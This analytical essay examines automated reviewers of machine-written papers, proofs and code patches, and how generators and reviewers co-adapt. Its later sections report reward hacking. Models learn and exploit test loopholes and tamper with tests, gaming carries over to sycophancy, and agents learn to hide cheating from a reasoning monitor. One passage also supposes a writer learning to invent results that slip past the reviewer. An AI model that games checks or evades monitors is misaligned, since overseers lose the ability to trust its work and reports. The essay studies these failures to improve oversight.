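Luo and colleagues list several papers by AI research systems that passed peer review. One, by The AI Scientist, was the first fully machine-generated paper to pass review at a workshop, which is usually easier to get into than the main conference. Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main ACL conference in 2025, but people checked its work at three stages. These cases show that some machine-written papers can satisfy human reviewers, but not how common such papers are, since nobody knows how many weaker ones the same systems could have produced.

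Mathematics offers stronger evidence because experts can check a proof line by line. Shao and colleagues' model solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, after a long search on each problem. Experts gave its proofs 118 points out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Iacob and colleagues ran one of their tests on proofs that the displaced grader had given full marks. This test penalised graders for recognising any correct proof in that pool as correct.

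The most direct evidence comes from the DeepSWE search in the October 2026 version of Iacob and colleagues' paper, because tests show which patches worked. The six reviewers that the search promoted and later displaced had accepted about 1,027 patches, of which about 906 (88%) passed their tests. The paper is inconsistent about whether this search used a pool of earlier outputs when choosing reviewers. If it did, nearly nine in ten of the pool's "reject" labels were wrong. The 88% mainly reflects how good the coder was, because those reviewers accepted almost everything. The share could be very different for generated papers, but there is no equivalent test for them.

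### Recognising style instead of judging quality

If every good example is human and every bad one is machine-written, a reviewer can get everything right by recognising machine-written text. The Red Queen system avoids this extreme because its anchor also contains human papers that a conference rejected. But no machine-written paper counts as good, so a reviewer gains nothing by accepting one.

The earlier reviewer from the worked example accepted 76% of good human papers and rejected 92% of bad ones. If it also rejects half of the pool, its combined score is 0.735. Adding a rule to reject any paper that looks machine-written would raise the score to 0.836 if the rule catches 95% of machine-written papers and wrongly catches 5% of human ones. The reviewer would be no better at judging quality, and it would be nearly useless for guiding the search because it would reject almost every paper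 from good and bad writers alike.

The adversarial reviewer doesn't appear to work this way. Its instructions are to look for a clear contribution, sound methods and well-supported claims, with no mention of machine authorship, and it accepted about 30% of the papers by the two Red Queen writers. A milder version of the shortcut is harder to rule out, because a reviewer's instructions wouldn't reveal whether it applies a standard such as "unclear novelty" more harshly to text in a familiar machine style.

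#### Putting machine text on both sides

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the shortcut. They trained a critic, their name for the reviewer, on step-by-step solutions to problems. Instead of labelling solutions by who wrote them, they compared final answers:

good examples = expert solutions + generated solutions whose answer matches the expert's

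bad examples = generated solutions whose answer differs + expert solutions with errors inserted

Each group now contains text in both styles. The team made the damaged expert solutions for school mathematics problems by flipping plus and minus signs, altering numbers or swapping the final answer with an earlier result.

They tested these changes on a model with 3 billion parameters. When the critic learned only to separate expert solutions from generated ones, the generator trained on its scores solved 31% of the problems. With labels based on matching answers, the generator solved 56%. These labels also raised the chance that the critic scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one from 62% to 77%. Adding damaged expert solutions raised that chance to 85%, but didn't clearly help the generator, which stayed at 56–58%. It also made the critic less sensitive to style, as the correlation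 between its scores and the solutions' formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

This method still depends partly on a verifier, because comparing answers with the expert's is the same as using an answer key wherever the expert is right. It can also mislabel solutions, since faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. A paper has no final answer to compare, so a developer could copy only half of the method, by inserting errors into accepted human papers. That would add to the bad papers in a human style that the Red Queen system already has. The system lacks good papers in a machine style, which are harder to identify.

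### What equal acceptance rates can show

Iacob and colleagues claim that the adversarial reviewer is equally strict on human and machine-written papers. Their evidence is that it accepts 32% of human papers and 29–31% of those by the two Red Queen writers. Similar rates would mean equal strictness only if the papers were equally good, and no person assessed the generated ones.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. The worked example implied that the adversarial reviewer accepted 62% of the good human papers and 2% of the bad ones. If it treats machine-written papers in the same way, then:

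acceptance rate = 0.62 × share of good papers + 0.02 × share of bad papers

| Generated papers that are good | Acceptance rate at the same standard |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 47% | 30% |
| 75% | 47% |

The observed acceptance rate of about 30% is consistent with equal treatment only if about 47% of the Red Queen writers' papers are as good as accepted conference papers. The reviewer is too lenient with these papers if only a quarter are that good, and too strict if three quarters are.

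The 32% acceptance rate for human papers also depends on the test set, half of which consisted of accepted papers. If accepted papers had made up a quarter of the set, which is closer to a real conference, the same reviewer would have accepted about 17% of the human papers. Its 29–31% acceptance rate for the Red Queen writers would then have looked like favouritism towards machines.

#### The case for correcting leniency

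Iacob and colleagues justify the pool as a correction for the self-preference they report in the baseline's reviewer. The pool pushes the search towards a harsher reviewer, while the anchor still rewards the reviewer for accepting good human papers. On this view, a few wrong labels do less harm than the leniency the pool helps to remove.

Like the claim of equal strictness, this defence depends on how good the generated papers are. There is good reason to think they are usually worse than the human ones. The writers started from only a title and an abstract, and none of the edits that led to the best writer gave it a way to run experiments. A draft could repeat real results from the abstract, or from a published paper the model remembered, but it would have to make up any others. A conference should reject a paper with invented results even if it is well written.

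The pool's labels are therefore probably right for most of these papers, and the leniency is probably real. But the same argument counts against the claim that the new reviewer is well calibrated. If most of the papers contain invented results, a 30% acceptance rate is far too high, and the rate for human papers is the wrong target. The objection to the pool would be stronger for a system that ran real experiments, since more of its papers might deserve acceptance.

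### Using pairs that differ in correctness

The DeepSWE anchor avoids the problem of origin by pairing a working patch with a failing one, both written by language models. For each failing patch, Iacob and colleagues took the highest level of reasoning effort at which any of three models had failed and picked the attempt that came closest to passing. This makes the failing patches hard to reject for superficial reasons.

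The two patches in each pair can come from different models or different levels of effort, so they may differ in length or style as well as correctness. The team's conclusion that each pair "differs in correctness alone" is therefore too strong. A developer could reduce these other differences by taking both patches from the same model at the same level of effort, but would lose tasks that the model always passes or always fails.

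Pairs also don't guarantee that a reviewer treats good work fairly, as the final DeepSWE reviewer's many rejections of working patches show.

The data were easy to collect because the benchmark had already published thousands of attempts with test results. For papers, people would have to judge the machine-written drafts. Reviewing 100 drafts three times each would take 300 reviews, and the reviewers would still disagree about many of the drafts. A developer would also need new drafts as the writing model changed. Even so, a small set of good machine-written papers would give the automated reviewer a reason to accept one, which the current score does not.

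### Treating the pool as unlabelled

A developer who can't label the papers could stop assuming that they are all bad. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) takes this approach with simulated robots. In the usual method, a discriminator learns to tell a robot's behaviour from an expert's. As more of the robot's attempts succeed, the discriminator still has to classify them as failures, so it may start to rely on irrelevant details of the scene.

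Xu and Denil instead treat the robot's attempts as an unknown mixture of successes and failures. Applied to papers, the idea is to work out how many bad papers a reviewer accepts without knowing which ones are bad. Let η be the share of the pool that is good:

share of the pool that is bad but accepted = acceptance rate on the pool − η × acceptance rate on good papers

The last term comes from papers already known to be good. Suppose 30% of the pool is good and the reviewer accepts 90% of known good papers. It should then accept 27% of the pool even if it rejects every bad paper. If it accepts 35%, the other 8% are bad papers accepted by mistake. If it accepts none, the formula gives −27%, which is impossible, so the reviewer must be rejecting good papers in the pool.

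Xu and Denil train the discriminator with a loss that has the same structure:

loss = η × G(known good) + max(−β, B(pool) − η × B(known good))

G is the average penalty for not classifying examples as good, and B is the average penalty for not classifying them as bad. The "max" limits how far the second part can fall, and β is a small allowance for random variation between batches. In the example with papers, if β were zero, a reviewer would gain nothing by rejecting more than 73% of the pool.

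In one task, a robot arm had to lift an object. As training went on, the ordinary discriminator still correctly classified the expert demonstrations it had trained on, but it increasingly classified other expert demonstrations as failures. The new discriminator classified both sets correctly. The arm trained with it lifted the object nearly as well as the expert. On a harder task, stacking blocks, it did much better than the arm trained with the ordinary discriminator.

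#### The cost of guessing the share

The method works only if η is roughly right. In the lifting task, the discriminator classified everything as a failure when η was too low and everything as a success when it was too high. Xu and Denil got the best results with η at 0.5, and kept it fixed even though they acknowledge that the true share should rise as the robot improves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which uses the same kind of loss, also keeps η at 0.5.

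For papers, a developer could estimate η by having experts read a sample of the pool. If they judged 15 of 50 papers good, the true share of good papers in the pool would probably lie between 19% and 44%. Even the lower end of that range is far from the zero that the current score assumes. The experts would need to read a new sample whenever the pool changed.

Even with a good estimate, a reviewer could accept the right number of papers from the pool but choose the ones that sound most human instead of the best ones. The calculation assumes that the good papers in the pool resemble the known good ones, but the known good ones were written by humans and differ in style. Treating the pool as unlabelled removes the reward for rejecting everything, but it doesn't fully remove the shortcut of judging papers by their style.

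### Labelling new outputs by repeated checking

Shao and colleagues found a way to label individual outputs without asking an expert about each one. As their proof generator improved, its errors became subtler and human labelling took longer. They noticed that a reviewer which misses a flaw once may find it on another attempt, and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. Their procedure uses both facts:

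1. The reviewer analyses the same proof n times, independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the model checks that report m times. The report counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported problem survives the checks, the proof counts as correct.
5. Proofs that fit neither case go to human experts or are left out.

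Under this procedure, a proof counts as good unless the checks confirm a specific flaw, which reverses the pool's assumption. The procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Labelling one proof takes 48 calls to the model if it is analysed 16 times, four analyses report problems, and each report is checked eight times. The benefit can be large if the reviewer sometimes notices the flaw. A reviewer that finds a particular flaw 20% of the time has a 97% chance of finding it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and about an 86% chance of finding it at least twice, which matters if the developer requires two valid reports.

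If the model never notices a flaw in a proof, repeating the check doesn't help, and the proof enters the training data as correct. Leaving out the unclear cases also removes the ones a reviewer could probably learn the most from. For papers, a model could repeatedly check for contradictions or claims that the reported results don't support, but it couldn't discover from the text alone that the writer had invented those results.

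### Giving the reviewer the logs and code

Records of the research could reveal what the text hides, as they did for the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested. The first version of their study, from 2025, shows how the auditor's errors changed:

| Auditor's evidence | Flawed projects detected | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% |

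Given only the paper, the auditor flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones. The extra records helped most with leaked test data, which is often visible in the code. They raised the auditor's accuracy on this flaw from 45.5% to 80.0%. However, the researchers had inserted some of the flaws by hand, and these may have been easier to find than natural ones.

If these error rates applied to a pool of 30 good papers and 70 bad ones, the auditor would wrongly reject nine of the good papers instead of all 30, but it would miss about 15 of the bad ones. The real result would depend on what made the papers bad, because the study covered only four kinds of flaw, and a paper can be unoriginal even if its logs are perfect.

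Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code for research by AI systems. This would make each review longer and more expensive, and the reviewer would need to confirm that the records were genuine. The Red Queen writers had no way to run experiments, so they couldn't provide records of any. A reviewer that asked for such records could reject their papers for missing evidence, without considering who or what wrote them.

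### What a wrong rejection means for authors who write with AI

Iacob and colleagues see calibrated automated reviewing as "a safeguard for peer review, not a replacement." But if a conference used such a reviewer even just to screen submissions, its mistakes would also affect people who do their own research and use a model to draft, translate or polish the text. Their papers may resemble the pool in style but not have its faults.

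Suppose a conference receives 200 good papers, half of them drafted with AI. The adversarial reviewer accepts 62% of good human-written papers, so it would accept 62 of the 100 written without AI. If it penalized machine style enough to halve that rate for the AI-drafted papers, it would accept only 31 of them. The anchor might not reveal the difference if few of its papers were written with AI. Authors might not notice either, because the reviews could give ordinary reasons for rejection, such as weak novelty.

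The evidence of leniency also comes from papers that a model wrote in full. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found that AI reviewers generally don't favour papers written with AI help. If that holds, people who write with AI help have no advantage for the pool to correct, and a reviewer that is harsher on machine style would disadvantage them.

Before using the reviewer, a developer could test whether it penalises the style of model-written text. A model would rewrite accepted human papers, and people would check that the research was unchanged. The checking would take time, because models sometimes change the substance when they rewrite. If the reviewer accepted fewer of the rewritten papers than of the originals, it would be penalising the style. The test doesn't require people to agree on how good each paper is, because both versions report the same work.

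## How generators and reviewers come to exploit each other

Even a reviewer trained on perfect labels would face new papers from a generator that has adapted to it. The developer then changes the reviewer, and after several rounds the two may have adapted to each other without the papers getting better. Experiments have shown some forms of this mutual adaptation, but others are still predictions.

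### A prover that does best with its own grader

A generator may simply learn what one reviewer likes. CycleResearcher's writer seems to have done this with a reviewer that never changed, since human experts scored its selected papers far lower than the reviewer did. The proof experiments by Iacob and colleagues offer a similar check on a grader that evolved alongside its prover. Only one of the three graders in the main comparison came from the Red Queen search, and leaving it out changes the result:

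| Prover | Average of all three graders | Without the Red Queen grader | Red Queen grader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25 pipeline (designed by people) | 4.07 | 4.08 | 4.05 |
| Baseline (HGM-H) | 3.73 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| Red Queen generalist | 3.73 | 3.63 | 3.95 |
| Red Queen specialist | 4.33 | 4.03 | 4.95 |

Without the Red Queen grader, the specialist trails the IMO25 pipeline by 0.05 points, but that grader alone puts it 0.90 points ahead. The difference measures the prover's home advantage:

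home advantage = lead with its own grader − lead with the other graders = 0.90 − (−0.05) = 0.95 points out of 7

The same pattern appears in full marks, the only score the search counted as a success. The Red Queen grader gave full marks to 12 of the specialist's 20 proofs, while the other two graders gave them to 8 and 9. For each of the other three provers, all three graders gave full marks equally often.

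These results could mean that the prover had learned its grader's preferences, or that the grader recognises good proofs the other graders miss. On proofs with human marks, the Red Queen grader agreed with people more closely than the other two did. A mathematician could probably settle the question by marking the specialist's 20 proofs, but Iacob and colleagues used only automated graders.

The papers show a much smaller home advantage. With the adversarial reviewer, which came from the same search, the specialist writer's acceptance rate was 21 percentage points above the baseline writer's. With the other three reviewers, the average lead was 18 points. The three-point difference is too small to suggest that the writer had learned the adversarial reviewer's preferences. However, all the reviewers and writers ran on GPT-5.5, so the comparison can reveal a preference that comes from one reviewer's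 instructions, but not one that comes from the underlying model.

### Whether the skill of finding gaps survives a new reviewer

If a generator has learned only one reviewer's preferences, replacing that reviewer removes the advantage. Replacement would help less if the generator had learned a more general skill, such as working out what a check doesn't cover. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) argues that models do learn such a skill and keep it when the reward changes.

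The main experiments used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured real success. The pass rate on the reward tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

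During training, the team repeatedly showed the model finished programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests and why. Two other models scored the answers. The model learned to judge correctness around step 27, to predict test results around step 47 and to explain the loopholes in the tests around step 103. It began exploiting the loopholes regularly only around step 164.

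At step 180, when about 40% of its programs exploited a loophole, the team made copies of the model and continued training them with different rewards:

| New reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests with two of the three loopholes closed | Within 60 steps, 49–61% of programs exploited the one still open |
| The complete tests | Exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3% |
| The complete tests for 80 steps, then the original tests | Exploitation returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time |
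| Random numbers | The ability to explain the loopholes faded almost to the level of an honest model |

A correct reward therefore suppressed the cheating without removing what the model had learned. This is weaker evidence that the skill would carry over to an unfamiliar reviewer, because the model already knew the loopholes by step 180 and relapsed quickly after the researchers brought back the original tests. A stronger experiment would give the model a new check with gaps it had never encountered, and compare its behavior with that of a model that had never trained on a faulty reward. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that the skill may take a different form when the reward does not come from running code.

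*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, provides more direct evidence of transfer. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although sycophancy was not rewarded. Training a model for sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detection transferred less well between these two areas. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors scored 0.55–0.62 when the transfer involved coding.

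Neither paper tested reviewers of scientific writing. In the Red Queen system, the writer's weights never change, so a general skill of this kind could persist only in its instructions and code. Erasing the old reviewer's verdicts doesn't remove either, and later versions of the writer inherit both. An instruction to work out what reviewers tend to overlook could survive every replacement of the reviewer. This is only a prediction, and there is some evidence against it, because one of the edits that produced the winning writer added an instruction to avoid prose that seeks acceptance.

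A developer who can question the generator during training may get an early warning of exploitation. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a score based on the generator's answers crossed a warning level about 40 steps before exploitation became frequent. Some saved versions had a high score but exploited loopholes less than 5% of the time, and twenty steps later the average rate was 37%. The questions concerned known loopholes, so this method might miss one the developer hasn't thought of.

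The team also suppressed the internal activity linked to the skill, which lowered the rate of exploitation by 26 percentage points. Accuracy on coding tasks that had no test to game barely changed (61% before, 59% after). But more programs failed the reward tests in the ordinary way, and the team does not present suppression as a fix without drawbacks.

### Shared models, weights and code

A generator and reviewer may agree because they have the same blind spot. In the Red Queen searches on code, 83% of the accepted code changes on DeepSWE and 90% on Polyglot affected parts that the coder and reviewer shared. Iacob and colleagues see this as an advantage because one edit can improve both roles.

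An edit can also make both roles worse in the same way. Suppose the coder and reviewer use the same function to turn a task description into a list of requirements. If the function leaves out a requirement, the coder doesn't implement it and the reviewer doesn't notice. The chance of this depends on how closely their mistakes are related:

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of requirements that the generator and the reviewer each miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each independently misses 10%, only 1% of requirements are missed by both. That share rises to 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 10% with a fully shared list.

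This agreement can arise without anyone intending it. If an edit drops a difficult requirement from the shared list, the coder's work becomes easier to accept, so a search that selects for acceptance will tend to keep the edit.

#### Whether an anchor would reveal the agreement

Labels from an outside source can expose a fault that both the generator and the reviewer miss, if the labeled examples contain that fault. On DeepSWE, the labels come from tests that neither agent controls. A reviewer that overlooks a requirement those tests check will wrongly accept some failing patches and lose credit.

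Papers are harder because the anchor contains only human work. Suppose a fault appears in one of the anchor's 50 rejected papers but in 40% of generated ones. A candidate reviewer that notices the fault gains at most one correct verdict on the anchor, which adds 0.005 to the combined score, too little to affect most replacements. The adversarial pool would contain many more examples of the fault, but they help only if the search has produced a reviewer that notices it. This is less likely when all the candidates run on the same model and share most of their code.

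Some adaptation between the two roles is useful. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained critics to give a writing model feedback it could act on. Training the writer on revisions guided by a critic tailored to it raised its benchmark score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 points for critics tailored to two other models. A reviewer tailored to a writer's limits can thus give it better advice, but this does not make the reviewer a fair judge of the result. Kim and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether the advice had worked.

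#### One model rewarded for consistent reports

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, trained a single model to write research reports and evaluate them. Their method, SCORE, differs from the Red Queen system in what it rewards the reviewer for. For each question, the model first acts as the evaluator and chooses criteria and their weights. It then writes eight reports and, as the evaluator again, scores them. The two roles receive different rewards:

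report's reward = accuracy score × (1 + weighted sum of the scores on the chosen criteria)

evaluator's reward = average agreement between the reports' conclusions

The evaluator therefore gets a higher reward for criteria under which the model reaches the same conclusion each time, whether or not it is right. If all eight reports make the same mistake, agreement is 100%. If four are right and four make that mistake, only 12 of the 28 pairs agree, or 43%, so the evaluator gets a lower reward even though more reports are right. RARO also uses one model for both roles, but it rewards the discriminator for recognising the expert's answer, so the two roles have opposing objectives.

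Zhu and colleagues describe consistency as a sign of stability, not a measure of correctness. As an outside control, they have GPT-5.2 adjust the evaluation environment every five training steps, including the criteria the evaluator can choose from. Reward hacking still occurred when they froze the report-writing role and trained only the evaluator. According to their analysis, the evaluator learned to choose superficial criteria that made the reports more alike. The share of valid citations fell sharply because careful citation made the reports vary more.

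When both roles kept learning, the share of valid citations rose in all four combinations of model and research agent, in one case from 36% to 66%. But with three reports per question, the rewards hardly improved, and with ten, the model's outputs suddenly lost their variety. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the more precise rewards made both roles change too quickly.

Overall scores on a benchmark of research reports rose by 2.5 to 5.0 points. SCORE's lead over DPO, a simpler method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, ranged from 0.06 to 3.94 points. Readability fell in all four cases. GPT-5.2 also judged the final reports, so the model might have learned to suit GPT-5.2's preferences. The benchmark would show this as an improvement, and only people or a different judge could distinguish it from a real one.

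### Too strict to guide, or too easily satisfied

A reviewer may become so strict that the generator can no longer learn from it. Ye and colleagues saw signs of this when their discriminator started too far ahead of the generator, and the final DeepSWE reviewer rejected most working patches. Suppose a reviewer accepts only 2% of a generator's papers and GRPO compares them in groups of eight. The reviewer accepts nothing in 85% of groups, so every advantage in those groups is zero. At an acceptance rate of 30%, this happens in only 6% of groups.

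Searches over prompts and code have a similar problem. If two writers' acceptance rates are 30% and 60%, about 20 papers from each are enough for the gap to be twice its standard error. If the rates are 1% and 2%, it takes about 1,200 papers from each. Graded scores, like those of Bou and colleagues' discriminator, can reduce this problem.

Both sides may also settle at a low standard, where any small change to the generator makes its work less acceptable to the current reviewer and any small change to the reviewer lowers the reviewer's reward. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this a mediocre stable state. It is a particular risk when the reviewer gains from the generator's success.

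*DecoEvo* (2026) addresses this risk in a system that improves the instructions of two agents, one that answers open-ended questions and one that writes the scoring rubrics. Their joint score can rise because the answers get better or because the rubrics get easier, so the method never rewards the rubric writer for a rise in the total score. Instead, it examines individual answers, including pairs with nearly equal scores, to find where a rubric fails to distinguish between them. It uses separate sets of held-out questions to choose which changes to each agent to keep.

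The Red Queen system avoids the same incentive by scoring reviewers on the anchor and pool instead of on how many papers they accept. It can still stop improving if no candidate reviewer detects the faults that the writers have converged on.

When scores stop rising, the work may be good, or the tests may be missing its remaining faults. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) gives an example from software. An AI agent added features to a program that analyses computer networks, and repaired the program until it passed every test. For one feature, the program had initially failed 100 of 316 test scenarios. A second agent then read the repaired code and wrote new tests for situations the original tests had not covered. In every run, the program failed some of these new tests. The second agent eventually ran out of ideas for tests too, but the program could still have had faults.

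### Whether every fixed check is eventually outgrown

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) argues that this problem is unavoidable. Developers want a coding agent to do what a person intended, but they can reward only something measurable, such as passing tests. People never fully specify what they intend, so the measure always misses part of it. Training widens this gap because a more capable generator finds more ways to satisfy the measure without doing what the person intended. Eventually the generator either exploits the measure or satisfies it so easily that the score stops being informative. The paper concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as generators improve, so the reward has to change with them.

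Their experiments support part of this argument. When agents only had to pass tests, some looked up existing solutions or tampered with the tests. The team added a model to filter out badly specified tasks and a system to monitor the agents. Across three software benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The experiments don't show that these new checks will eventually fail too, or how soon.

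A program that checks every step of a formal proof is an exception to the general claim. It doesn't become less reliable as provers improve, because it tests exactly the property it is meant to test, though people still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A check on generated programs needs to be right only about the programs that a generator actually writes. Rice's theorem, which the Qwen Team cite, doesn't rule out a reliable check of this kind, because it implies only that no program can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. The general claim is strongest for work like scientific papers, where every available check is an approximation.

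Even when a check needs replacing, the replacement may not solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit their rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated adaptation can lead to "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". In that equilibrium, the generator still exploits the reviewer, but in ways that are harder to see.

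An experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gives clear evidence that generators can learn to evade reviewers. A monitor that read coding agents' written reasoning detected cheating better than one that saw only their actions. But when the researchers included the monitor's verdict in the reward, some agents learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning, which made the monitor less useful.

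A paper writer could adapt in a similar way, though no experiment has yet shown it. Suppose half of a writer's papers contain invented results, and the reviewer accepts all the others. If the inventions are clumsy at first and the reviewer detects 80% of them, it accepts 60% of all the papers. The writer may then learn to invent results more carefully, so that the reviewer detects only 20%. The acceptance rate rises to 90%, although half of the papers still contain invented results.

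Wang and colleagues recommend using either outside evidence, such as human preferences, or direct competition between the generator and reviewer. A developer could also keep one check out of the reward and use it only for monitoring, so the generator has no direct incentive to evade it. But if the developer keeps choosing generators by this check, it becomes part of the selection.

### How to test for co-adaptation

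During a search, a developer normally sees only how each generator does with the reviewer of its own time. Real progress and mere adaptation can look the same from there, but testing every generator against every reviewer can tell them apart. The figures below are invented acceptance rates for two searches:

| Generator | Search A: reviewers 1, 2, 3 | Search B: reviewers 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 20%, 10% | 40%, 15%, 20% |
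| 2 | 60%, 40%, 20% | 15%, 40%, 15% |
| 3 | 75%, 60%, 40% | 20%, 15%, 40% |

In both searches, each generator gets a 40% acceptance rate from its own reviewer. But in search A every reviewer accepts the later generators' outputs more often, while in search B each generator does well only with its own reviewer. The pattern in search B could also result from the cycling described earlier.

The test takes less work than it may seem because all the reviewers can judge the same papers. With ten generators writing 50 papers each, it would need 500 papers and 5,000 reviews. The Red Queen system already keeps its old papers and reviewers. Iacob and colleagues' panel of four reviewers is a partial version of this test, but it doesn't include the reviewers that the search displaced.

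#### Judges from outside the search

Even the pattern in search A could be misleading if all the reviewers share a weakness, so some judges should run on a different model. Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B during training to score their critics' feedback and the resulting revisions. They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the same examples, four candidates for each of 200 prompts, under the same instructions. The two judges chose the same best candidate for 89.5% of the prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance.

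The training signal was therefore not just a quirk of one model, but it could still reflect preferences that both models have and people don't. The agreement among Baumann and colleagues' AI reviewers also suggests this risk. Kim and colleagues' check also used examples from training prompts. Repeating the check after every round would show whether the judges agree less as the writer adapts to one of them.

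Kim and colleagues also asked three students to compare two writers' answers to 50 writing prompts without knowing which system had produced them. One writer's critic had kept adapting to it, while the other's had been trained once and then frozen. By majority vote, the students preferred the first writer's answers on 36 prompts and the second's on five, with eight ties and one prompt without a majority. The automatic benchmark also favored the first writer, but by only 0.76 points (76.72 versus 75.96).

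People may need to check only a few accepted papers if the developer chooses them well. If 10% of accepted papers share a fault that readers would recognise, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one paper with that fault. Adding papers on which the usual reviewer and an outside judge disagree would probably turn up more faults. But the developer has to keep the random sample separate, because only that sample can be used to estimate how common a fault is, and because the reviewer and the outside judge may both miss the same fault.

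#### When a better generator makes the reviewer look worse

Checking a reviewer only on new papers can also mislead. Developers may measure a reviewer that checks a single requirement by how often its verdict matches whether the whole task succeeded, and retrain it when that figure drops. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) argues that the figure can drop because the generator has improved.

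Suppose a reviewer checks only for false citations and detects them perfectly. At first, 40 of 100 papers have false citations, 10 fail for other reasons and 50 are good, so the reviewer's verdict matches the overall result for 90 papers. Later, the generator has stopped inventing citations, and of 100 new papers, 30 fail for other reasons and 70 are good. The reviewer passes all of them, so its verdict matches the overall result for only 70, although it detects false citations as accurately as before and the papers are better.

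If the developer retrains the reviewer on these new papers, its training data will contain no false citations. The reviewer may learn to predict the other failures and lose the ability to detect false citations, which it was built to do. The developer would not notice the loss until a new generator or a new kind of prompt brought false citations back.

Keeping earlier failures as a permanent test set would catch this. An adversarial pool could supply some of those failures, as long as someone has confirmed what is wrong with each paper.
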